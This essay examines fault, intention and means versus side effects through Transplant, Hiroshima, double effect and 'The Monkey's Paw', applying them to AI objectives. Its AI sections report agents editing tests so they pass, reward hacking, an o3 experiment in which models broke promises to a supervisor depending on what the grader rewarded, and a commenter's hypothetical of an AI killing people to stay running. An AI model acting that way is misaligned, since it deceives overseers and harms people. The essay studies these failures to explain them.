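# Good Ends by Evil Means: Fault, Intention and Outcomes in Humans and AI

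## Fault, intention, means and side effects

Moral philosophers have long asked whether a good result can excuse the harm someone did to reach it. The question now also matters for AI systems, because people usually give them a goal without listing everything they must not do to reach it.

In a standard example called Transplant, five hospital patients will die unless each gets an organ, such as a heart, liver or kidney. A sixth man has come in for routine tests, and his tissue matches all five. A surgeon kills him and gives them his organs, which saves their lives. The version in *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules out easy answers by stipulating that nothing else will save the five and that nobody will ever catch the surgeon.

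Most people immediately say that the surgeon is at fault, but there are three questions here. The first is whether the operation was wrong, given that it left more people alive than doing nothing would have. The second is whether the surgeon intended the man's death or, as he might protest, only the removal of his organs. The third is whether the surgeon is the kind of being that can deserve blame at all, which is easy to overlook when the surgeon is a sane adult but not when it is a surgical robot.

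### Wrongdoing, blameworthiness and liability

Saying that someone is at fault can mean that their act was wrong, that they deserve blame, or that they are legally liable. Usually all three are true, but any one can be true without the others.

A person can act wrongly without being to blame. Some utilitarians think that an act's actual results settle whether it was right. If a woman pays for a runaway teenager's bus ticket home and the teenager dies when the bus crashes, they say that she acted wrongly but blamelessly, since her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash. Their opponents find this absurd enough to refute the theory. But the distinction between wrongdoing and blame doesn't depend on the theory, because ordinary excuses rely on it too. *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) treats excuses as considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is an appropriate response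 to wrongdoing. An excused act is still wrong, whereas a justification shows that the act was not wrong to begin with.

Blameworthiness without wrongdoing is harder to find. Suppose a man talks a colleague he hates into a job that he expects to make her miserable, and she flourishes in it. He broke no law, and if only results determine whether an act is wrong, he did nothing wrong. Yet he seems to deserve blame for his malice. Many people think there is no blameworthiness without wrongdoing, as Murphy (2011) notes in *Blameworthiness, Wrongness and Luck*. They could reply that trying to hurt the colleague was itself wrong.

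A person or company can be legally liable for harm without intending it or being careless. Many legal systems apply this rule, called strict liability, to defective products, so a dairy may have to compensate a customer who became ill from its milk even if it took every reasonable precaution. For serious crimes, however, the prosecution must normally prove that the defendant had a certain state of mind, such as intention. Lawyers call this the fault element.

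People say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, or a cat for a broken vase, meaning only that it caused the damage. *Blame* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets that sense aside and discusses blame as a response to moral agents. Most theorists hold that agents are blameworthy only if they have the capacity to reflect, deliberate and decide, had some control over the act, and were not innocently ignorant of what would follow. Someone who has these capacities but acted under coercion, for example, has an excuse, while a being that lacks them is exempt because morally blaming it makes no sense.

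"Responsible" is a looser word than any of these. In *Praise and Blame*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies only that an act belongs to a person in a way that lets others reasonably expect her to answer for it. *Responsibility Without Wrongdoing or Blame* defends the stronger claim that a person can be morally responsible for an action that was neither wrong nor blameworthy. On that view, a driver who hit a child through no fault of her own could still be responsible, and be right not to walk away as a bystander would.

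### Bob's garage

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of arson to explain what it means to intend something. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would.

The money is Bob's end, the reason he does the rest. Burning the garage is his means, because he does it to get the money. The loss of Alice's car is a side effect, which he causes, here knowingly, but which does not help him get paid. To tell these apart, Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if a given result were guaranteed anyway, a test they later state mathematically. Bob would not burn the garage if the insurer were certain to pay, but he would still burn it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

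Bob has direct intent towards the money and the fire because he aims at both, the money as an end and the fire as a means. He has only oblique intent, also called indirect intent, towards the loss of the car, because he knows it is almost certain to follow from what he does but does not aim at it.

A small change to the example would make the car's destruction a means rather than a side effect. Suppose the insurer is suspicious of fires that burn only the policyholder's own property, and Bob is counting on the ruined car to make the fire look like an accident. Alice still loses her car, and Bob foresees the loss as clearly as before, but he now needs the car to burn, so he directly intends its destruction. If he had not known the car was there, he would not have intended its loss in either sense, though he might still have been careless not to look.

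The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew this distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional, he wrote, when the prospect of it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person saw that it was likely but was not moved to act by the prospect. His example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot at the stag, seeing that he was as likely to kill the king, the king's death was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, the death was directly intentional but only "mediately" so, as a means. If he killed out of hatred, with no further aim, it was "ultimately" intentional, as an end. Bentham's oblique intention is broader than the modern term, which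 covers only results that the agent knows to be almost certain. A lawyer today would probably call the shot at the stag reckless.

None of these labels settles who is at fault. *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life uses a harm as a means, regrets it, and does nothing wrong. Calling the loss of Alice's car a side effect does not clear Bob, who still owes her a car. The line between means and side effects can also be hard to draw, because some harms lie so close to the means that it seems artificial to call them unintended. Philosophers have not resolved this difficulty, and the surgeon in Transplant exploits it when he says that he wanted only the organs and would have been delighted had the man somehow lived without them.

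### Outcomes and intentions

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the classic version, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone. The agent's intention does not itself make the act right or wrong.

Their opponents hold that intention can also affect whether an act is right. According to the principle of double effect, for instance, a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

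Transplant is awkward for consequentialists, and they disagree about how to answer it. Some accept that the operation would be right. They add that the case is so unlike real life that nobody should trust a moral intuition about it. They also say that real surgeons should not calculate when to kill their patients, because people who make such calculations make disastrous mistakes. On this view, consequences determine which act is right, but they are not what the surgeon should think about when deciding.

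Others revise their account of what is good. If a killing is worse than a death from illness, then one killing might outweigh five deaths, which would make the operation wrong. Critics respond by changing the case so that the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them. The surgeon can now prevent five killings by committing one, so the revised theory again implies that he should operate, and most people still think that would be wrong. A further revision lets the surgeon give extra weight to killings that he himself commits. This gives the expected verdict, but it brings the theory much closer to the view of its opponents, who already held that it matters who does the killing.

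### Models, agents and objectives

The AI systems that now raise these questions are mostly built around language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, over an immense number of examples, so that its output improves. Developers then refine the result, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for undesirable ones.

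An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It typically consists of a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The user states the goal in ordinary words. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents differ from earlier systems that only generated text or images because they can act, with direct effects on the world. For example, a chatbot could draft Bob's insurance claim, while an agent could file it for him.

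The objective is the measure of success that a system is built, trained or told to pursue. During training it may be a score, for example from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In use it may be an instruction such as "book the cheapest flight". The system need not want either of these in the way a person wants things, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to ascribe intentions to AI systems at all.

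### Two gaps

People often state an objective that only imperfectly captures what they want, a failure researchers call goal misspecification. For example, "Save as many of these five patients as you can" is a reasonable instruction, but it includes nothing about the man in the next room.

Programmers see a milder form of this. They check software with tests that specify what the code should produce. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about AI agents, cites three in which the agent edited the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. If the instruction was only to make the tests pass, the agent followed it but left the software broken. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these cases are evidence that this happens, but not of how often. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system does the same kind of thing to score well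 in training or testing, using a method its designers did not want. In all such cases, whoever chose the objective may be partly at fault.

Even when the objective is good, a system's reasons for acting can also differ from what its behaviour suggests. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a simple video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program became good at getting it. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin had not been, on its own, a sufficient reason for what the program did. A program trained on levels with coins in many places did go for the coin.

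Good behaviour can hide this gap for a long time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should, describes agents that took the less risky reading of ambiguous instructions without pointing out the ambiguity, and calls this "safety-by-luck". Similarly, an assistant who deletes the right file by coincidence has not been careful, even though no damage was done.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated a model's reasons by experiment. They used training versions of o3, an OpenAI model, that had received reinforcement learning for capability but no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) that rewarded finishing the task, and said that OpenAI's leadership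 preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then received a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

For a version from late in training, the copy given documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, about as often as the model had before it saw any documents. The copy given documents in which the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown during training. The documents may also have encouraged honesty just by mentioning it so much, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than the untreated model. That could account for some of the drop to 9%, but not for the difference between the two copies, because both had read about honesty.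 Someone who watched only the second copy of the late version could not have told how much its high rate of promise-keeping depended on the grader.

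## Truman and the killing of civilians to end a war

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and within days Japan announced it would surrender. Eleven years later Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who had authorised the attacks. Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher there, tried to stop it. Her case against Truman resembles the case against the surgeon in Transplant, except that Truman's decision was real and many people still defend it.

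### Anscombe's protest

Anscombe was a Catholic and a former student of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. She had held a research fellowship at Somerville College since 1946, according to Teichman's *Elizabeth Anscombe* (2002). She spoke against the degree in the assembly that had to approve it, and won very little support. When Truman came to collect it in June 1956, a newsreel commentator called him "a firm friend of this country" (Learning on Screen, *Harry Truman Honoured*).

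She published her reasons in a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*, whose central claim is that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. She called people innocent if they were neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight, even if they were not blameless in every respect. A farmer whose wheat might feed soldiers still counted as innocent. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were full of such people. Braggoscope's *Elizabeth Anscombe* (2023) puts the number of civilians killed in the tens of thousands, and many estimates of the total dead are well above 100,000. The Americans killed these civilians to make Japan's government surrender. If Anscombe is right about what murder is, Truman was a murderer, however many lives he saved.

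Truman's defenders reply that the bombings saved more people than they killed, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. Henry Stimson, Truman's former secretary of war, wrote in 1947 that an invasion might have caused over a million casualties among American forces alone. Casualties include the wounded, and historians have found much lower estimates in the wartime planning papers, so Stimson's figure is a poor guide to how many would have died. But an invasion would also have killed a great many Japanese soldiers and civilians, and people were dying across Asia for as long as the war went on, so the bombings may well have saved lives on balance.

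Anscombe granted that, given the conditions, the bombs probably prevented a huge number of deaths. But she thought the Allies had created the choice between bombing and invasion by demanding unconditional surrender, which ruled out a negotiated peace. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have agreed to terms acceptable to the Allies. Even so, her point should trouble people who care only about outcomes, since an act that is better than one alternative may be much worse than another that nobody tried.

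### Double effect

Anscombe was not a pacifist, so she had to explain how anyone could fight a war without committing murder. Even a careful attack on a naval dockyard will probably kill people who have nothing to do with the fighting. She answered that the attackers may foresee those deaths without choosing them as a means. This is the principle of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century.

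Aquinas was writing about killing in self-defence, which Augustine had condemned because he thought it came from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects ..." A man who fights off an attacker may both save his own life and kill the attacker, and if he intends only to save himself, he does nothing unlawful. But Aquinas added that if the man uses more violence than he needs to defend himself, he acts unlawfully despite his good intention.

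Later Catholic writers turned this passage into a set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, under which a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect only if all four of the following hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
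4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The argument that the bombings saved lives is relevant only to the fourth condition. Even if it is correct, the bombings fail the third condition if Japan surrendered because of the civilian deaths.

Truman described the attack on Hiroshima as though it met the third condition. In a radio address on 9 August 1945, he called the city a military base and said the Americans had chosen it to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. Hiroshima did contain an army headquarters, but the crew aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city, and the target committee had wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, counts the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as state terrorism, meaning roughly that a government intentionally harmed innocent people to intimidate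 and coerce others. He adds that such an attack is no less wrong when a democratic public supports it.

Philosophers usually discuss two imaginary pilots rather than Truman and his advisers, whose intentions historians can argue about indefinitely. In McMahan's version, both pilots are fighting for a just cause, and both bomb a military facility, destroying it and the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber attacks the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The raids kill the same number of children, and each wins the war. The doctrine of double effect permits only the tactical bomber's raid.

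Still, a foreseen harm is not always acceptable. A doctor may perhaps give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain while foreseeing that it could shorten her life, but he may not give a lethal dose for kidney stones, even if he intends only to stop the pain. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in 1977 that people who foresee harming others must also accept some extra risk or burden themselves to reduce the harm. A pilot, for example, might have to fly lower to aim better. The customary rules of war also require an attacker to warn civilians when circumstances permit, a duty philosophers never mention when they describe the tactical bomber. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, goes further and challenges Anscombe's assumption that someone who bombs a munitions factory merely foresees civilian deaths.

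### The closeness problem

A defender of Truman could also say that Truman needed only to show Japan's leaders what the weapon could do, not to kill anybody, and that he would have been relieved if every resident of Hiroshima had somehow survived. The surgeon in Transplant makes a similar claim when he says he wanted only the organs.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who doubted that the distinction between means and side effects matters morally, showed how far such a defence can go. In his 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, he first tried to say exactly how the two bombers' intentions differ. Neither wants deaths for their own sake, and both expect them. Bennett imagined asking each pilot whether he would have been less likely to carry out the raid had he believed that it would kill no civilians.

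Whether each pilot would still bomb if he believed that no civilians would die depends on which of his other beliefs change. If none do, the terror bomber still expects the raid to break the enemy's morale, and both pilots go ahead. If each pilot also revises every belief causally connected with the deaths, both cancel. The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall, and the tactical bomber, who knows he cannot destroy his target without killing civilians, concludes that the target will survive. To separate the two, Bennett let each pilot revise his beliefs only about what the deaths would themselves cause. The terror bomber then cancels because he no longer expects the raid to cause terror, while the tactical bomber goes ahead.

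So there is a difference, but Bennett could not see why it should matter morally. Both pilots would rather win without killing anyone. Both would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the terror bomber because the deaths help him and the tactical bomber because they show that he probably hit his target. Bennett did consider a contrast that seems more important, which is that if a civilian survives the bombing, the tactical bomber may be glad, whereas the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb. He set this aside because double effect is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain. But deaths are seldom certain outside philosophers' examples, and anyone living near the target would have good reason to fear the terror bomber more.

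Bennett then applied his test to the terror bomber. The bomber needs people to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead, so the civilians' bodies only have to be inoperative until then. If they all came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. He knows this will not happen, but his plan does not depend on their staying dead. By the test, then, he does not intend to kill them. Similarly, an arsonist like Bob needs his garage to be in ashes only until the insurer pays. Bennett thought these results absurd, and took them as evidence that nobody can define "intended as a means" precisely enough for it to matter much in morality.

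A natural response is that nobody can intend to blow a man apart without intending his death, because the two are too close. Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, had suggested that defenders of double effect might say something like this, but warned that they would struggle to say how close is too close. Bennett made the more basic complaint that nobody had explained what closeness meant here or why it should matter. A person can intend an act under one description and not another, so it does not help to say that blowing a man up simply is killing him. Someone who pulls a trigger without knowing that the gun is loaded intends to pull the trigger but not to kill, even if pulling the trigger and killing are the same act.

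Perhaps the best short answer is one that Bennett himself mentioned. Supporters of double effect could accept that the terror bomber intends only a lengthy disintegration of the civilians' bodies, and condemn him for that. Destroying someone's body is a terrible thing to aim at, whether or not one also aims at the victim's staying dead. But supporters would then have to add to the list of forbidden aims each time someone came up with a new excuse.

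Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, proposed a more general solution in 1989. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. Quinn called it direct agency when the agent does this and the victims are harmed partly as a result. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he needs the civilians in the explosion, whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians, so his agency towards them is indirect. Quinn's test also counts as direct the agency of the surgeon in Transplant, who needs the man's body on the operating table.

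Quinn's test solves the closeness problem by applying to more acts, including some that most people approve of. One example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Catholic writers traditionally said that he merely foresees his own death. By Quinn's test, he deliberately involves himself in the explosion and is harmed as a result, so he uses himself just as he would use another man by pushing him onto the grenade. It may be enough to answer that he volunteered, but then consent rather than double effect explains why his act is permissible.

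Quinn's version is also less strict than Anscombe's. He held that harm done through direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, not that it can never be justified. Someone who accepts his view would have to conclude that Truman used the people of Hiroshima, but would still have to ask how many lives the bombing saved.

### Whether intentions make acts wrong

All these writers except Bennett assume that a person's intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. McMahan reports that moral philosophers generally agreed on this until about the 1970s, and that double effect has since probably become a minority view. Two of its most influential critics, Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, were not consequentialists. They thought that what an agent may do depends on facts about the world, and that we learn about the agent from his intentions.

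Thomson imagined a pilot who asks beforehand whether he may bomb the facility next to the hospital. The principle of double effect seems to imply that the answer depends on his intentions. He may bomb it if he wants to destroy the facility, but not if he wants to kill the children in the hospital. Thomson found it absurd that a pilot should decide by "looking inward" at his own motives. The reasons for and against the raid concern the hospital, the facility and the war, and they are the same for any pilot.

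Thomson also described a man called Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson said that surely he may give it to her. If so, even an intention to murder does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Scanlon agreed. He argued that an intention to do harm can show what is wrong with how a person decided, and so affect how we should judge him, without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. He added that people cannot simply choose which considerations to see as reasons. A woman might save a man she hates only because his death would enrich a political rival. Telling her to save him for a better reason would be pointless, and nobody thinks she should have let him die.

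McMahan answers each of these arguments. The terror bomber does not need to look inward, because he already knows his intention and is asking whether he may bomb for that reason. Even Thomson agrees that frightening the enemy is not a good enough reason to kill children. Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not with the intention of killing her. McMahan adds that "permissible" has more than one meaning, since an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes. The woman who saves her enemy is a poor example because she does nothing wrong in trying to keep money from a rival. Supporters of double effect need only require people to avoid acting for wrongful reasons, not to act for the best reason.

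Some critics say that the terror bomber's victims have no special complaint. If a tactical bomber would have been allowed to kill them anyway, the pilot's motives shouldn't matter to them. McMahan replies that this argument proves too much. He imagines someone who may let a stranger be murdered because rescuing him would mean suffering several broken bones. That doesn't mean she may shoot the stranger herself to preserve his organs for transplant, even if he would have died at the same moment anyway. Most of the critics agree, because they think killing is worse than letting die, so they too believe that facts about the agent can make an act wrong when the victim ends up no worse off.

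The critics must also explain what makes terror bombing wrong, if not the bomber's intention. Thomson suggested that it seldom or never achieves anything worthwhile that other methods could not. But then the wrongness of terror bombing depends on whether it works, which is awkward in the case of Hiroshima because Truman's defenders say it did work. Scanlon answered that an attack that kills civilians must bring a military advantage, such as the destruction of weapons, and that spreading terror does not count as one.

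McMahan challenges Scanlon with the case of a third bomber, whose enemy holds regular referendums on the war and will surrender automatically if support falls too low. He bombs a district where nearly everyone supports the war, and changes the result by killing enough of them, not by terrorizing anyone. McMahan argues that gaining a military advantage is not good in itself and justifies killing only because it helps to win a just war. If civilians may die as a side effect of winning that way, it is hard to see why Scanlon should object to a method that wins the war without the military advantage. Yet almost everyone would say that the third bomber murders his victims. Scanlon could say that the killing is a cause of victory in this case and only a side effect in the tactical bomber's. But McMahan thinks the order of causes seems to matter much less without the idea of someone using people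 for a purpose. Thomson disagreed with him about this kind of case, judging that one may send a runaway trolley round a loop of track where one person's body will stop it before it hits five others.

McMahan admits that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intentions relevant to what people may do. He argues that their relevance explains many firm convictions more simply than any rival account does. That is a respectable reason, but it will not persuade someone who is willing to give up those convictions.

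Suppose a commander has good military grounds for bombing the facility and must choose between an incompetent pilot with decent motives and an excellent one who wants to kill the children. McMahan also thinks the commander may send the excellent pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly, because commanders are responsible for their subordinates' actions but not their motives. This reasoning would not justify Truman's decision if he himself approved the bombings because of the terror they would cause.

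### Right acts and good agents

Consequentialists can accept much of what Thomson and Scanlon say, because they already separate whether an act was right from whether the person who did it is good. Bennett described this as a difference between two kinds of moral thinking. Someone deciding what to do has to consider what he may do and what counts as a good reason for it, but not his own future intentions. His intentions become important afterwards, when people decide how much to blame him.

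Bennett therefore thought that what a terror bomber does might be morally all right. But in later work, which McMahan quotes, he said it could not be all right to do it "without compunction", or without taking the harm to civilians into account and looking for less lethal alternatives. He asked the same of the tactical bomber.

On this view, whether the bombings were right is a separate question from whether Truman deserves blame. If they led to a better result than anything else he could have done, they were right, but he could still deserve criticism if he was indifferent to the people he killed. The evidence suggests that he was not. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that on 10 August Truman had halted further atomic attacks because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. But if Japan would have accepted reasonable terms in July, the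 bombings were wrong, and how much blame Truman deserves depends on whether he could have known that.

Anscombe would have rejected this division. A man who kills innocent people reluctantly and for a good cause has still chosen to kill them, and she thought any moral philosophy that could not condemn him was badly flawed.

### A rule for people who cannot trust themselves

Some consequentialists nevertheless end up close to Anscombe's rule. They advise everyone, not only surgeons, against calculating when to kill. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gives an evolutionary argument for such a rule. He suggests that humans evolved to sincerely believe that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for their own. On his account, revolutionaries may be sincere when they promise to rule better than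 the tyrant they overthrow, because their ancestors believed such things, seized power, and left more descendants.

If that is true, the feeling that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky compares the human mind to a computer with "corrupted hardware", whose errors look like plain facts to the person making them. A person who knows about the fault can adopt a rule to guard against it, such as never cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe. He proposes a similar rule against murder. The rules sound paradoxical, but he regards them as consequentialist because they are meant to produce better results than case-by-case judgment would.

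This changes how one should respond to examples like Transplant. Yudkowsky imagines replying that a human being can never know that killing one person will save five. He admits that this reply partly evades the question, because people do sometimes face such choices. Every legal system, for instance, implicitly accepts that imprisoning the guilty will mean imprisoning some innocent people.

The argument fits Truman only in part. He already had power, and nobody suggests he bombed Hiroshima to get more. But leaders at war have other reasons to believe that a drastic act is necessary, and the rule against murder would apply to them too. The rule would also have a practical advantage over the fourth condition of double effect, because a leader could follow it without first estimating how many people an invasion would kill.

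Yudkowsky does not think the rule applies to every kind of mind, and he would not endorse it for a society of AIs that made accurate estimates. If a well-designed AI could save five people from a train only by pushing one person in front of it, and judged it wiser to push, he would not take that as a sign that something had gone wrong. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in such an AI. He does expect that a very intelligent system would usually find a better option than either, and he allows that a single AI living among humans would have to consider what they might learn from its example.

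In the comments, Phil Goetz objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that corruption is peculiar to humans. It might instead result from competition, in which case competing AIs could benefit from corrupt behaviour, whether they evolved it or worked it out in a millisecond. Another reader replied that an AI could drop a behaviour once it stopped being useful, but conceded that its reasoning might still lead to results people would not want. Jef Allbright thought the rule had less to do with human weakness than with the difficulty of predicting any act's consequences, which would affect an AI too. Someone else noted that corrupted humans would build the AIs.

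One commenter, Nancy, extended the argument to an AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against hostile AIs. Such an AI might think it was justified in killing a million people to stay in operation. Richard Hollerith answered that this was very unlikely, because a lone superintelligence could stay in power easily and stop rivals by cutting off their access to computers. He assumed that the AI would have no serious competitors, which Goetz had questioned.

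These objections look stronger now than they did in 2008. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that had turned out as its designers intended. The experiment with o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggests that training can give a model reasons for acting that nobody chose. Such a model may not love power as humans do, but its estimates could still be biased in its own favour, and a rule against terrible means would then be useful for much the same reason as it is for humans.

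Another justification for the rule does not depend on corruption. In a 2012 discussion of the post, one reader argued that a tribe whose members never cheat for power will do better than one whose members cheat whenever it would help, because members of the first tribe can trust each other. If that is right, even a perfect reasoner would have cause to keep the rule, at least among others who could not check its reasoning.

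### Dirty hands

Anscombe and the consequentialists agree that Truman's decision was either wrong or not. Other philosophers have found this too simple. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel distinguishes a concern with what will happen from a concern with what one is doing. He argues that people who feel the force of both may face situations in which every course of action, including doing nothing, seems unacceptable.

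Walzer took up that suggestion in *Political Action* in 1973. He noted that the philosopher R. B. Brandt had denied that anyone could ever be forced to choose between two wrong acts, because there were always guidelines to follow and calculations to make. Walzer sided with Nagel. He argued that a political leader may have to do something that is exactly right in utilitarian terms and yet be guilty of a moral wrong, which he called having dirty hands. One of his examples is a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer wanted leaders who would give the order but would know that they had done wrong.

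Someone who takes this view could say that Truman was right to use the bomb and is still guilty of killing the people of Hiroshima. Walzer himself did not say so. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he held that a government may deliberately kill civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when its community faces an enemy as terrible as the Nazis and has no other way to survive. Britain may have been in that position early in the war, but the United States was not in it in 1945, and Walzer, like Anscombe, thought the United States should have tried to negotiate.

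The obvious objection is that the idea of dirty hands contradicts itself, which is the first issue listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. If an act was the right thing to do, all things considered, then it was not wrong, and a person cannot be guilty of doing it. Kai Nielsen, who wrote the chapter "There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands" in a collection edited by Primoratz (2007), argued that a leader who chooses the lesser evil does no wrong and is not guilty, even if he feels guilty.

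Defenders of dirty hands reply that "wrong" can mean two things. An act can be the best one available and still wrong somebody, as when a person breaks a promise to one friend to save another's life. She made the right choice, but she owes the first friend an explanation and perhaps something more. Likewise, the tortured man has a complaint against the leader even if the leader could not have done better. This removes the contradiction, since "he should have done it" and "he wronged someone by doing it" can both be true. But it does not obviously support guilt, because a critic can agree that the leader owes his victim an apology or compensation and still see no reason to call him guilty.

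The disagreement matters in practice because Walzer thought that leaders with dirty hands should be punished, and that they should not choose their own punishment. To his critics, it seems unjust for citizens to punish a leader for doing what they wanted him to do. Neil Levy argued that such a leader does not even deserve blame, because blame presupposes that he had a morally acceptable option and failed to take it. Anscombe would have said that Truman had such an option, because he could have offered Japan terms and, if Japan had refused them, still declined to bomb its cities.

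## The monkey's paw and goals that say nothing about means

Truman approved the means as well as the end, but someone who gives a machine a goal often chooses only the end and finds out about the means later. "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story from 1902, has become a standard illustration of how badly this can go.

### Two hundred pounds

In *The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, Sergeant-Major Morris, back from India, shows the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The holy man who put the spell on it wanted to teach people not to interfere with fate. Morris has used his own wishes and turns pale when he mentions them. He throws the paw on the fire, but Mr White snatches it out. Morris tells Mr White not to blame him for what happens.

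Mr White already has everything he wants, so his son Herbert suggests wishing for £200 to pay off the house. The next day a man from Maw and Meggins, the firm where Herbert works, comes to say that Herbert has died in the machinery. The firm admits no liability, but it offers his parents £200 in recognition of his services.

Ten days after the death, Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again. This wish also omits the condition Herbert should be in, and Mr White could recognise the body only by its clothes. That night someone knocks at the front door. Mrs White is already drawing back the bolt when her husband makes his last wish, and she opens the door to find nobody there.

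If the paw caused the accident, Herbert's death was a means rather than a side effect, since the firm paid because he had died. Mr White intended none of this. He ignored a warning, but it was vague and gave him no reason to think his son was in danger. The holy man is easier to blame because he meant the paw to bring its owners grief.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, kept returning to this story. He used it in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* to argue that machines would do what people asked, which might not be what they should have asked for. The newspaper lost track of the drafts and never ran the essay, but John Markoff published excerpts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013).

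*The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular 1950 book, revised in 1954, gives the sum as £100 and distinguishes two dangers. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it follows its instructions literally. A machine that can learn need not decide as its owner would, so it is more like the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, who comes out of his bottle intending to kill the man who freed him.

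In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. He wrote that if you ask for £200 without adding that your son must not die for it, you will get the money "whether your son lives or dies". A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included that side's survival.

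Wiener thought the speed of machines made this worse. People usually correct a badly stated goal as they go, because they can see where it is leading. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier. He argued that if nobody can intervene in time, the purpose put into the machine had better be the one people really want.

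He had no doubt that people were responsible for the results. He suspected that some people admired machines partly because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision, and he compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He also counted armies and corporations as machines when they use people as "cogs and levers and rods". The visitor from Maw and Meggins would be one of these cogs, since he tells the Whites he is only obeying orders.

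### Why an omitted harm counts for nothing

A planner is a program that lists possible plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest average score. If it scores results only by the money they bring in, two results that differ only in whether Herbert is alive get the same score. The planner will choose a plan that kills him if that plan brings in a penny more than every other plan, even though it has no bias towards killing him. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this implicit indifference, where an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a complicated environment may cause great disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage.

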